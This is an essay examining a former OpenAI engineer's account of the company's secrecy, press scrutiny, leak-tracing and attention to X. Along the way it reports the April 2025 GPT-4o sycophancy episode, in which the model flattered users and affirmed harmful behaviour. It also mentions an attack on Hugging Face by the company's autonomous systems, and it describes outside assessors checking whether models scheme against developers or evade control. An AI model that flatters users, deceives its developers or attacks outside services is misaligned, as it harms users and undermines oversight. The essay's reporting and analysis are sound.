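# Calvin French-Owen on secrecy, press scrutiny and public attention at OpenAI

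## The author, the essay and what he was placed to see

"Reflections on OpenAI" is an essay about working life at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Its author, the software engineer Calvin French-Owen, published it on his personal website on 15 July 2025, three weeks after he left the company. Most of it deals with everyday matters, such as how teams form, what the code looks like and how a small group releases a product. Three of its claims bear on how open OpenAI is with the public and with its own staff. French-Owen writes that heavy outside scrutiny has made OpenAI very secretive, that the company pays close attention to X (which he calls Twitter), and that no personal drama lay behind his decision to leave.

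### From Segment to Codex

French-Owen came to OpenAI as a company founder, with no background in AI research. He had co-founded Segment, whose software combines the scattered data a business holds about each customer. Twilio (2020), which sells cloud communications software, announced on 2 November 2020 that it had completed its purchase of Segment for about $3.2 billion in its own shares.

French-Owen joined OpenAI in May 2024 with some misgivings about having a boss again, and told few people in case the job did not suit him. He hoped to learn how the models were trained and where their abilities were heading, to work with good people, and to launch something. His first project was an internal tool resembling Connectors, which links ChatGPT to a user's other applications.

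The launch was that of Codex, a coding agent that takes a written task, works on the code by itself in its own environment and returns a proposed change. OpenAI had decided in November 2024 to launch such an agent during 2025, and by February staff were using several internal versions. French-Owen cut short his paternity leave to help. A week after his return two teams merged, and the combined group went from the first lines of code to a public product in seven weeks. He counts about eight engineers, four researchers, two designers, two people on the commercial side and a product manager. Five of them stayed up until four in the morning before the launch to deploy the software.

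Codex came out in May 2025. He reports that it generated 630,000 pull requests (code changes submitted for review) in its first 53 days, or about 78,000 for each engineer on the team. He took the total from a public tracker.

French-Owen says that the public scrutiny of OpenAI and its habits as a consumer company startled him because Segment sold to businesses. His sense of what is unusual reflects that experience. He says that many of OpenAI's infrastructure engineers came from Meta. Someone with ten years at Facebook or Instagram might have found the same press attention unremarkable.

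### The view from one team

French-Owen says he wrote the essay because there was a lot of noise about OpenAI but few first-hand accounts of what its culture feels like. His model was Nabeel Qureshi's "Reflections on Palantir", a similar memoir about the data-analysis company. He promises to reveal no trade secrets, and he keeps that promise. When he lists the markets where OpenAI wants to compete, he mentions a handful that it has not announced but does not name them. He also says that the opinions are his own, and that OpenAI is a big place and the essay is "my little window" into it.

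OpenAI had a little over 1,000 people when French-Owen arrived and more than 3,000 a year later. Because it grew so quickly, thirteen months there was enough to put him in the top 30% by length of service. He knew about the company's earlier years only second-hand.

He writes that growth on that scale breaks everything from reporting lines to hiring. Nearly everyone in leadership was doing a drastically different job from the one they had done two or three years before, and in a footnote he attributes about 70% of leaders' departures to that alone. The percentage is his guess about leaders in general and does not cover his own reasons for leaving.

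In his closing thanks, French-Owen names 28 colleagues, roughly 1% of the staff. Nine taught him how things worked and nineteen were on the Codex team. That gives an idea of how many people he knew well, though he also dealt with others, including the engineering managers of ChatGPT. He warns that there is no single OpenAI experience, because the research, product and commercial sides work to very different timetables, and some teams sprint while others look after long training runs.

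Within that circle he could see a good deal. Nearly all communication ran through the messaging service Slack, and he received about ten emails in his whole time at the company. Senior executives, including the chief executive Sam Altman, posted on Slack regularly, so an engineer could watch them take part in the daily work. When the Codex team asked for experienced help to meet its launch date, two ChatGPT engineers joined the next day. He worked in the company's shared code repository and found half a dozen separate libraries for jobs like managing queues. He helped forecast Codex's computing needs, and learned that one of its niche features cost as much in graphics processors as Segment's entire infrastructure. Hundreds of colleagues could have contradicted details like these, and he had little to gain by inventing them.

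Other passages draw on less first-hand knowledge. He got the idea that each researcher acts as a "mini-executive" from the head of the Codex project, and he describes the training of large models only in outline. He says he is sure that Meta, Google and Anthropic watched OpenAI as closely as OpenAI watched them, but he is assuming this.

French-Owen also gives no account of matters that an engineer on a product team does not normally see, such as the board's decisions and the reasons for them, the company's legal affairs, and its negotiations with investors and governments. He mentions revenue and spending only as figures that the company guarded closely. Some of the missing subjects were in the news the week the essay appeared. *AI #125*, an issue of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter on AI, discussed the essay just after an item on OpenAI's plans for the nonprofit that heads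 its corporate structure. The item noted that the company's charter commits it to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) benefits all of humanity, while a newer mission statement refers to building AGI. French-Owen did not attend the meetings where he might have learned whether the new wording reflected a change of purpose.

French-Owen writes that safety is "more of a thing" at OpenAI than one would guess from reading Zvi Mowshowitz or the online forum LessWrong, where many posters worry about catastrophic risks from AI. He says a large number of people were developing safety systems. He saw more focus on practical risks, such as hate speech, self-harm, help with biological weapons, and prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model), than on what he calls theoretical ones, such as an AI that seeks power or improves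 itself at a runaway pace, though people worked on those too. Most of the safety work went unpublished, and he thinks OpenAI should publish more of it.

His position in the company may have influenced this. Someone building a product is more likely to meet the colleagues who keep it from doing harm than those who study how a future model might escape control. He allows for this by adding that he speaks from his own viewpoint.

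Zvi was glad to hear French-Owen's impression and found it believable that much work stayed inside OpenAI. But he replied that he could not judge work he had not seen, that keeping it private could make it less valuable, and that OpenAI's idea of safety differed from his. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay on why labs hold such work back, gives French-Owen some support. It cites current and former employees of frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, who say that some safety research remains unpublished, partly out of concern for public relations. The essay calls this evidence limited and anecdotal, and also lists more innocent explanations, such as the time it takes to write a paper and the danger that others could misuse the results. French-Owen made the stronger claim that "most" of the work is unpublished, and the only evidence for that is his own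 estimate.

### A research group with a consumer product

French-Owen compares OpenAI in its early days to Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory in New Mexico that built the first atomic bombs. In his telling, a group of scientists and tinkerers at the edge of their field happened to produce a consumer app that spread faster than any before it. OpenAI later developed ambitions to sell to governments and large businesses. As a result, people who joined at different times want different things from the company, and those who have been there longest are the most likely to see it as a research lab or a nonprofit working for the public good.

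His account of scrutiny depends on this history. He argues that OpenAI is the most visible of the large labs because it sells to the general public, and that it therefore attracts the most abuse. He attributes the company's secrecy to the scrutiny that this visibility brings.

French-Owen saw the consumer side of OpenAI for himself. Staff measured everything in subscriptions to ChatGPT's paid Pro plan. Even for Codex, a tool for programmers, the team designed the sign-up mainly for individuals rather than companies. When Codex appeared in ChatGPT's left-hand sidebar, traffic jumped at once, and he had never seen a product gain so much just from its position on a screen. He can only have heard about the accident at the start of the story, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a year and a half before he was hired.

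The essay could also support a different explanation, that the scrutiny came from the stakes of the work rather than ChatGPT's fame. French-Owen attributes the seriousness he felt at OpenAI to the goal of building AGI, the hundreds of millions of people who ask ChatGPT about everything from medicine to their troubles, the competition with Meta, Google and Anthropic, and the keen interest of the world's major governments. Only one of these depends on having a mass-market product. A lab that sold nothing to the public but pursued AGI against rich competitors would also attract journalists and have reasons to keep quiet. French-Owen had worked at only one lab, so he could hardly tell how much of the scrutiny came from ChatGPT's fame and how much from the stakes.

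### Obsession and chaos

Reactions began the same day. In *Reflections on OpenAI*, a blog post with the same title as the essay, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the essay crammed with detail about OpenAI's internal culture that he had not seen anywhere else. He excerpted the Los Alamos comparison and the passages on programming tools, chat's influence on the code and how large models come about, but not those on secrecy or Twitter.

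Thubron (2025), an article for the technology site TechSpot, is headlined *Former OpenAI staffer reveals culture of secrecy, speed, and X obsession*. "Obsession" is the site's word. French-Owen says that the company pays a lot of attention to Twitter and also relies on plenty of data about usage and growth. The article itself is milder than its headline and closes with his praise for the year.

Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI’s Culture of Secrets and Chaos* quotes French-Owen at length and mostly accurately, but it presents protecting intellectual property and controlling the narrative as reasons for the secrecy. Though plausible, neither reason appears in his essay, which gives scrutiny as the cause.

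*OpenAI Engineer Quits, Says Company Is Pure Chaos Inside*, by Tangermann in Futurism, gave the harshest version of French-Owen's essay, describing the company's rapid growth as "corporate bedlam". French-Owen used the word "chaotic" once, qualified by "slightly", to describe the merger of the two Codex teams. Tangermann also wrote that OpenAI was becoming more secretive and more serious because the stakes feel so high. French-Owen wrote that it was more serious than an outsider might expect, not that it had become more so, and he attributed its seriousness, not its secrecy, to the stakes.

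Shibu (2025), in the Entrepreneur article *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI*, correctly reports the dates, the team and the stated reason for leaving, but mistakenly says that Codex had reached 630,000 engineers, when that figure is the number of pull requests.

The word "chaos" still has some basis. French-Owen calls the main back-end program a bit of a dumping ground, says the automated tests broke more often than one might expect, and recalls three or four rival prototypes of Codex before the company settled on a launch. He sees these problems as normal effects of growing fast and says internal teams worked hard on them. He describes weeks of working until eleven or midnight and getting up at half past five with a newborn, and calls the launch one of the highlights of his career. He describes the year as a whole as "one of the best moves I've ever made" and advises founders whose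 start-ups are going nowhere to consider joining a big lab.

French-Owen is sympathetic to OpenAI and had reasons to stay on good terms with it. He thanks his former colleagues by name and says that the quality of the work might well draw him back. His assurance that everyone he met there was trying to do the right thing is less reliable for that reason, and it covers only the people he met. His complaints about unpublished safety work and messy code are more credible, since they were unlikely to please a possible future employer.

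French-Owen has since been open about this leaning. In August 2025 he described his opinion of his former employer as "admittedly biased", and a month later he attached a similar warning to praise for a new version of Codex. His posts from 2026 show him building software on his own. That February he was paying for both OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding tools, and he reported that Codex made fewer mistakes but was slow, and that he usually began his work in Anthropic's Claude Code.

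## How secrecy worked inside OpenAI, and what it was for

French-Owen describes OpenAI as a very secretive place and attributes this to the attention it attracts. He regularly saw the press break stories that the company had not yet announced to its own staff. When he told people where he worked, they had already made up their minds about OpenAI, and some Twitter users ran bots to spot features before their launch. He could not tell anyone in detail what he was working on, and the company had a handful of Slack workspaces with different permissions. It guarded its revenue and its burn (the rate at which it uses up cash) even more closely.

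His evidence could also support the reverse conclusion, because a newspaper can report news before the company announces it internally only if somebody inside has talked and the company has not yet told most of its staff. The stories he read therefore suggest both that OpenAI leaked and that it was already keeping news from its own employees. The bots are a poor reason for staff to keep quiet, since they presumably look for traces of unfinished features in websites and apps OpenAI has already released, and staff silence does not remove those traces.

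It is also unclear whom he meant by "anyone". Gizmodo took him to mean that engineers may not discuss their projects in detail outside the company. Shibu kept "anyone" but turned "couldn't" into a prohibition by OpenAI, which could also cover talking to colleagues. Windows Central's *Inside OpenAI’s Slack-driven evolution* reports that the scrutiny made it difficult for him to disclose any details while he was at the company, but doesn't specify to whom.

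The neighbouring sentences do not show which reading is right, since the one before is about outsiders with bots and the one after is about permissions inside Slack. His story of Codex supports the narrower reading, because if engineers could not talk to colleagues on other teams, Codex would probably not have borrowed two ChatGPT engineers so quickly, and he would probably not have known about rival prototypes.

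### Open habits and restricted projects

The rest of the essay describes a company that sounds very open. When French-Owen arrived and asked about the plan for the next quarter, colleagues told him there wasn't one. Small groups started projects without asking permission, and teams formed around whatever looked promising. Nearly all of this happened on Slack, where anyone in the channel could see it.

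The two descriptions are compatible because employees could be free to start projects without having access to all of the company's information. A Slack workspace has its own channels and members. Members can argue freely, follow one another's work and join in, while people outside may not know the workspace exists. An engineer at OpenAI could therefore start a prototype on his own initiative, using code and models he already had access to, and still be unable to look up the company's cash position.

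This secrecy may have caused some of the duplication French-Owen saw. He attributes the three or four Codex prototypes to people's readiness to act, which is probably the main cause. But groups that cannot see each other's channels are also more likely to build the same thing twice, and he doesn't give enough detail to show how much each cause contributed.

He was also working in one of the more open parts of the company. OpenAI planned to launch Codex within weeks, so a leak would have spoiled the launch but done little other damage. Research on a new kind of model is more sensitive because a rival who learns the method can copy it.

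### Guarding against rivals

A week before the essay appeared, the Financial Times reported a much stricter practice, known inside OpenAI as information tenting. Employees could work on or discuss a project only if they had clearance for it. For example, employees developing o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, could discuss the project, codenamed "Strawberry", only with colleagues who also had access.

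The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* summarises the other measures in the newspaper's report. OpenAI kept internal systems offline unless someone had explicitly approved an internet connection. This was meant to protect its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy. The company also introduced biometric controls such as fingerprint checks, tightened entry to its data centres, and brought in security specialists, including Dane Stuckey, formerly of Palantir, and the retired US general Paul Nakasone.

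The reported motive was fear of espionage, particularly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. DeepSeek was accused of building its models partly by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. US officials were also warning of industrial spying by China. OpenAI said the changes were part of a broader investment in security and that no specific incident had prompted them.

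The dates support OpenAI on this point, at least for tenting. It released the first version of o1 in September 2024, four months before R1, so the restrictions around Strawberry cannot have been a reaction to R1. Tenting also would not prevent distillation, because a rival can distill a model by querying a product on public sale. Clearances and offline machines protect the weights and the training method.

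OpenAI would have reason to fear that kind of theft even if no journalists were interested in the company. French-Owen's explanation therefore does not fit tenting well. Protecting intellectual property, a reason Gizmodo added to his account, fits it better. French-Owen does describe the large labs watching each other closely, but he does not connect that rivalry with the secrecy.

OpenAI was secretive before it released ChatGPT, which French-Owen's history leaves out. He ties the scrutiny to the consumer business that grew out of ChatGPT, but Karen Hao's profile of OpenAI in MIT Technology Review described a company preoccupied with secrecy and its public image in February 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT's success may still have made OpenAI more guarded.

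### Tracing leaks to the press

In February 2026, the news site The Information reported a practice that fits French-Owen's explanation much more closely. OpenAI's security team used a customised ChatGPT to look for the sources of leaks, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*. When an article about the company's internal affairs appeared, the team fed its text into the tool, which had access to internal documents and to employees' Slack messages and email. The tool then pointed to files or channels containing the same information and showed who could open them.

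The concern here is plainly the press, because the search starts from a news story. The method also suits OpenAI because its staff do nearly everything on Slack, which leaves a searchable record of who could have known what. Each restriction on a channel shortens the list of suspects, so tenting makes leaks easier to trace, whether or not that was why OpenAI first adopted it.

The report relied on one person familiar with the matter, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. A list of people with access to a file would not prove who leaked it, because dozens may have read it and the reporter may have heard the news from someone who never opened it. The report also came eight months after French-Owen left, so it cannot confirm that the tool was in use while he was there. It does suggest that OpenAI was still worried about the problem he had noticed.

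### Safety work and the public

A lab that withholds information from journalists and competitors may also withhold it from outside researchers, who need much of it to check whether the lab's models are safe. French-Owen says least about these researchers when explaining OpenAI's secrecy. Elsewhere in the essay, he says that most of the company's safety work went unpublished and that it should release more, but he does not blame scrutiny for the lack of publication.

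Scrutiny could still be part of the reason some safety work goes unpublished. A paper showing that a model gives dangerous advice is useful to other researchers but also makes a bad headline. *On closed-door AI safety research* also mentions staff who say that labs hold some safety research under long embargoes, and it compares the labs with makers of self-driving cars, who are reluctant to share crash data because of competition. Much of the work French-Owen saw may have gone unpublished simply because it went into the product. A filter that catches messages about self-harm, for example, can be put to use without a paper.

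The Foundation Model Transparency Index roughly compares how much OpenAI and other developers disclose. Its researchers, mostly at Stanford University, score each company out of 100 on what it reveals about topics such as training data, computing power, and how people use its main model. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of the December 2025 edition, gives the company zero for disclosure of how it acquired its data. OpenAI had said only that its o3 and o4-mini models were trained on public information, material from partners, and material that users, human trainers and researchers provided or generated.

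The average score in that edition was 40, down from 58 the year before. OpenAI finished in the middle of the table, as did Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon, while xAI shared last place with 14. This fits poorly with French-Owen's theory. If scrutiny makes a lab secretive and OpenAI attracts the most, OpenAI should disclose less than its rivals, but on this measure it does not stand out. The comparison is loose, though, because the index covers what companies publish, not what they let their own employees see.

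### Outside assessors inside the company

Outsiders can also examine a lab's work without the lab publishing it. OpenAI's November 2025 post *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* describes independent testing as a way to validate the company's safety claims and guard against blind spots. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement (METR, 2026). OpenAI supplied the finished model, a "railfree" version, access to the model's raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about risk, but OpenAI's communications and legal team then had to review and approve METR's post.

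METR attributed this requirement to the sensitive information it had received. Lawyers might well check a text for trade secrets, but the involvement of communications staff suggests that OpenAI was also thinking about how the findings would look. To that extent, French-Owen's explanation also applies to safety reviewers, because a company that worries about the press will worry about anything a reviewer publishes.

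OpenAI promised outsiders much more access in September 2026, after details emerged of an attack by its autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic said it would let independent evaluators work inside the company, and on 12 September Sam Altman pledged that such evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before anyone publishes them.

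The case for such embedded assessments is that testing a finished model from outside reveals little about how a company trains, monitors and uses its models internally. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the same month, recommends running them continuously, with detailed public reports at least quarterly and a clear process for escalating disputes.

OpenAI's own programme began as a pilot. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names four participants:

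- Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) the group lists its questions: whether training rewards a model for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether the model's reasoning would give it away.
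- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It sets its own priorities within the agreed access.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, reviews the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and manipulation in its models.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, mainly helps OpenAI's own researchers find and correct problems during training.

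In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work. He also quotes OpenAI as saying that the access varies with the assessment and can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the staff responsible.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions in most detail. Transluce's staff have access to a handful of models for six weeks from early December, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more and approves the people Transluce sends. OpenAI pays for the computing but not for Transluce's work. Transluce states that this access is "not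 comparable" to an employee's.

Each group may publish a report, within limits. OpenAI sees Transluce's text in advance and may ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish any results on internal-only models. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI cannot demand that Apollo Research cut a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo Research may publish what it learns in conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. Both groups may tell readers when restrictions have affected their conclusions.

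In a dispute, Transluce goes first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly if that fails. The committee receives the full, unredacted report, so someone other than the assessors will see all the evidence. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, and the public has to trust it to act on what it reads.

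Some of these rules make sense as protection against rivals, because a report that described an unreleased model or a training method in detail would reveal what tenting is meant to keep secret. The limits on conversation are harder to justify this way, since the assessors have already agreed to confidentiality. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion.

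Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews with staff help assessors find what they have missed, but that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees. None of the four groups could read the internal Slack, where the company conducts nearly all its business and where staff are most likely to mention a problem in passing.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and can request a formal statement about things they have heard informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz was pleased that OpenAI had chosen credible partners when nobody was forcing it to, but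 thought the pilot fell short of Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI said the pilot met its commitments under an agreement called the White House Accord, but did not mention the pledge.

The scope was in dispute within three weeks. On 4 December 2026 EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo Research was accusing OpenAI of narrowing the project, possibly so far that Apollo could not answer its main questions. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) quoted Alex Meinke, the group's head of research, as writing that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". That interpretation would leave little of the plan to study how models behave in internal use. OpenAI called the complaint a mischaracterisation. Under METR's terms in June, a published statement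 like Meinke's might have needed OpenAI's approval, but this time the company had agreed that Apollo Research could publicly describe the limits on its work.

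## How press coverage and posts on X reach the company's decisions

OpenAI shared little with outsiders but paid close attention to what they said about it. French-Owen writes that if a tweet about OpenAI goes viral, "chances are good someone will read about it and consider it". A friend joked to him that "this company runs on twitter vibes", and he thinks this is perhaps not so wrong for a consumer company. He adds that OpenAI still did plenty of analysis of usage, user growth and retention (how many people keep coming back), but he considers the vibes equally important.

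French-Owen is less receptive to the press. He thinks it often maligns a company as visible as OpenAI, and he responds that the colleagues he met had good intentions. He gives no example of an unfair article, or of one that taught the company something. His colleagues' good intentions also don't rebut the criticism, because well-meaning people at many companies have made bad decisions, and an article can be right about a decision without accusing anyone of malice.

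Reporters gave the Twitter passage more weight than French-Owen had. Thubron used the friend's joke as a subheading and inferred that viral trends and public demand seem to have a big influence on future products. Gizmodo made a slightly stronger claim, calling them a powerful signal for what to build next. Another news report, *A former OpenAI engineer describes what it’s really like to work there*, said more cautiously that OpenAI sees viral posts and "possibly" responds.

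French-Owen says that OpenAI staff read X. His word "consider" suggests that posts sometimes change what people work on, though he doesn't name one that did. He never ranks posts above the company's own data. He claims that the two matter equally, but this is hard to check because he describes no decision in which they conflicted.

Separate evidence indicates that OpenAI follows both its user numbers and the public mood. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, the company reported that its daily and weekly user numbers were still reaching record highs. *How Elon Musk's X Shapes the AI Boom* (2026), a magazine column, quotes a memo in which Altman warned staff, after advances by Google and other competitors, "I expect the vibes out there to be rough for a bit." He was asking them to wait out the bad mood while OpenAI caught up, so an executive who follows the public mood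 does not always act on it.

### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI's measurements and the public's reaction differed once while French-Owen worked there, a few weeks before the Codex launch. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

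OpenAI explained the cause in a post of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company updates a model by training it on examples of ideal answers, then using reinforcement learning to reward answers that score well on several signals. The signals have different weights, so a new one can dilute the rest. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users' ratings probably added to the sycophancy, since people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

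Before launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and people seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares the results. But some of the expert testers who try out each model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about tone and style than about flattery, and the launch process included no specific test for sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots. OpenAI gave more weight to the good test results than to the testers' concerns and launched the model, which it called the wrong decision a week later.

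Users quickly noticed the sycophancy. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT uncritically praised almost any idea, including delusional and destructive ones, and growing concern among AI experts and former executives. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, ChatGPT answered with lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger", according to Bloomberg, as cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. Willison (2025) wrote on 30 April that several journalists had already contacted him about what he called a big story.

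OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Altman acknowledged on X that day that the model had become too sycophantic. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday, three days after the update reached everyone, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

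After a public outcry, OpenAI withdrew a model that its own A/B test had favoured. This is the best evidence that posts can outweigh the data, but the company had other reasons to act. Its testers had already had doubts, and its Model Spec, the published statement of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Reverting was also easy because the previous version was available. Neither of OpenAI's two posts about the withdrawal credits X in particular. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, thanks "everyone who's spoken up about this", which could equally mean people who complained on the company's forum or through the app.

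The ratings and the public complaints also reflected different reactions. The A/B test mainly captured reactions from people who had just received a compliment, which may well have led them to press thumbs-up. Many of the reactions on X came from people judging how ChatGPT had complimented someone else, as in a screenshot of it praising a user's hunger. In a case like this, it seems sensible to give vibes the weight French-Owen describes. Still, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. Most of them presumably posted nothing about the update, and some may have enjoyed it.

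Public pressure probably also led OpenAI to say more. Willison found the first post, published on 29 April, relatively thin, and Mowshowitz called it "paper thin" in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*. A user complained in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* that nobody was accountable and that "a twitter post is not sufficient". Three days after the first post, OpenAI published the second, which explained in detail how it trains and tests updates. OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the change in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it promised to describe even small updates in future. Willison was delighted with the second post and compared it to the report a good engineering team writes after an outage.

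French-Owen attributes OpenAI's secrecy to scrutiny, but here scrutiny seems to have made the company more open, perhaps because everyone could already see the fault and OpenAI had very little to protect by staying silent.

### GPT-4o comes back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from the menu for most people, and users wanted it back. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had not expected many of them to mind. In *Nick Turley*, a podcast interview recorded before the launch, he said that the average user among ChatGPT's 700 million a week probably didn't think about which model powered the product. He also said that "the vibes are good, at least we feel that way", and that most people notice vibes more than academic benchmarks.

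Many users complained on Reddit and X that GPT-5 felt colder and that OpenAI had taken away a model they relied on. Altman announced the next day that paying subscribers could keep using GPT-4o, and it returned within days. The following week he and other executives had dinner with a group of reporters, and, unusually, most of it was on the record. Platformer described the dinner as damage control after a rocky launch.

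Turley said in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next* that users had long told OpenAI they found the choice of models confusing and wanted the product to choose for them. The company had kept the old models on the $200-a-month Pro plan, where it expected to find the enthusiasts. He said its mistake was not realising how many enthusiasts were on other plans. By his account, OpenAI listened to users both before and after it removed the model, but misjudged which users it was hearing from.

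OpenAI also had commercial and practical reasons to reverse its decision quickly. Some of the people complaining were subscribers who could cancel, and OpenAI was still running GPT-4o for Pro customers, so it could give others access without building anything. Even a company that never looked at X would have had good reason to restore access once the cancellations and support requests came in.

The two outcries also pushed OpenAI in different directions. In April people objected that GPT-4o was too eager to please, and in August others objected to losing its warmth. OpenAI had restored a less flattering version in between, so the August group was not asking for the version criticized in April. But in May the company had written that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice and that it needed to treat this with great care. Loud demand for a model that people have grown attached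 to is weak evidence that the attachment is good for them. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite renewed protests, pointing out that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

### An amended defence agreement

OpenAI next reversed itself over a government contract. On 27 February 2026 Altman announced an agreement to supply OpenAI's models for the US Defense Department's classified networks. Hours earlier the government had broken with Anthropic, which had refused to give up its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Critics suspected OpenAI of accepting terms that Anthropic had rejected. On 2 March Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was working with the department to add explicit wording against domestic surveillance of Americans. He said the company should not have rushed the announcement and conceded that it had looked opportunistic and sloppy.

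The change again came about three days after the complaint. Altman apologized for how the deal looked, which connected the episode with public reaction, but he presented the new wording as clarifying OpenAI's existing principles. He was also under pressure from some OpenAI employees, who had publicly backed Anthropic's limits, and from some customers, who were leaving for its chatbot, Claude. Posts alone could not guarantee new terms, because the department also had to agree to them.

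This correction is also much harder for the public to check. Anyone with a ChatGPT account could see whether the flattery had stopped, but very few people can see how a military customer uses a model on a classified network, or how the two parties interpret a clause about surveillance. Critics can therefore get a company to change a contract and still be unable to tell whether anything has changed in practice.

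### Buying a talk show

In all three cases OpenAI was responding to a discussion that other people controlled. In April 2026 it bought TBPN, a daily online talk show about technology and business where some of that discussion happens. The show is popular with founders and investors and closely tied to X, where it streams live and circulates clips. OpenAI said the usual approach to corporate communications did not suit a company like itself, and that it had a responsibility to help create a space for constructive conversation about the changes AI brings. It promised that the hosts would keep their editorial independence, including the choice of guests.

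Critics doubted that a show owned by one of the largest AI companies could cover the industry independently. Having the show report to Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's political and policy work, added to the doubt. Mowshowitz responded with "RIP" in *OpenAI #16*.

The promise may hold, and regular viewers could probably tell if the hosts became less critical of OpenAI. It would be harder to notice the stories they never pursued, or the guests who declined to appear because a competitor owned the show. The arrangement also has a drawback for OpenAI, because hosts who work for the company are less likely to be the first to tell it that a product has gone wrong. The posts about GPT-4o were useful because the people who wrote them had no obligation to the company. But one show is a small part of the conversation on X, and OpenAI's critics have plenty of other places to speak.

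### Faults that nobody can post about

Paying close attention to public complaints can help a company correct mistakes sooner. OpenAI removed a harmful update within days, while a company that relied only on its metrics might have left it in place for months. Early warnings are more useful to a company that can act on them quickly, and French-Owen says, in a passage Gizmodo quotes, that OpenAI "changes direction on a dime" and goes all in once it has decided.

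OpenAI can also turn quickly towards whatever draws the loudest complaints. The April outcry was about a sudden change that people could capture in a screenshot, and restoring the earlier model did not deal with slower harm of the same kind. Mowshowitz noted that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some people's delusions before the update, and that the update made this much worse. These people are unlikely to complain, because the conversations may feel like insight to them. Kashmir Hill brought some of their stories together in a New York Times article about users whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them spiralling, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy responded to it in July 2025. French-Owen's complaint about the press leaves out this kind of journalism, which can reveal harms that never go viral.

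Users cannot see other dangers, such as a model that deceives its developers during training or poor security around an unreleased system. French-Owen saw more work on practical risks than on power-seeking AI. OpenAI's attention to the public might be part of the reason, since users can post damaging screenshots of hate speech and political bias. It cannot be the whole reason, because OpenAI also checks whether its most advanced models could help with biological weapons before it releases them, even if no one has posted about the problem.

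Public pressure over a visible fault can even improve how a company handles a hidden one. Before April 2025, the safety tests that could stop a launch at OpenAI dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and the company used its tests for deception mainly to track progress. After users complained about flattery in the sycophancy episode, OpenAI promised to treat deception, hallucination and personality as possible grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B results looked good. But people on X can't see whether OpenAI keeps that promise for a model it uses only internally. Finding out depends on employees who are willing to speak and on outside assessors with enough access.

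## His departure, and what current and former staff can say

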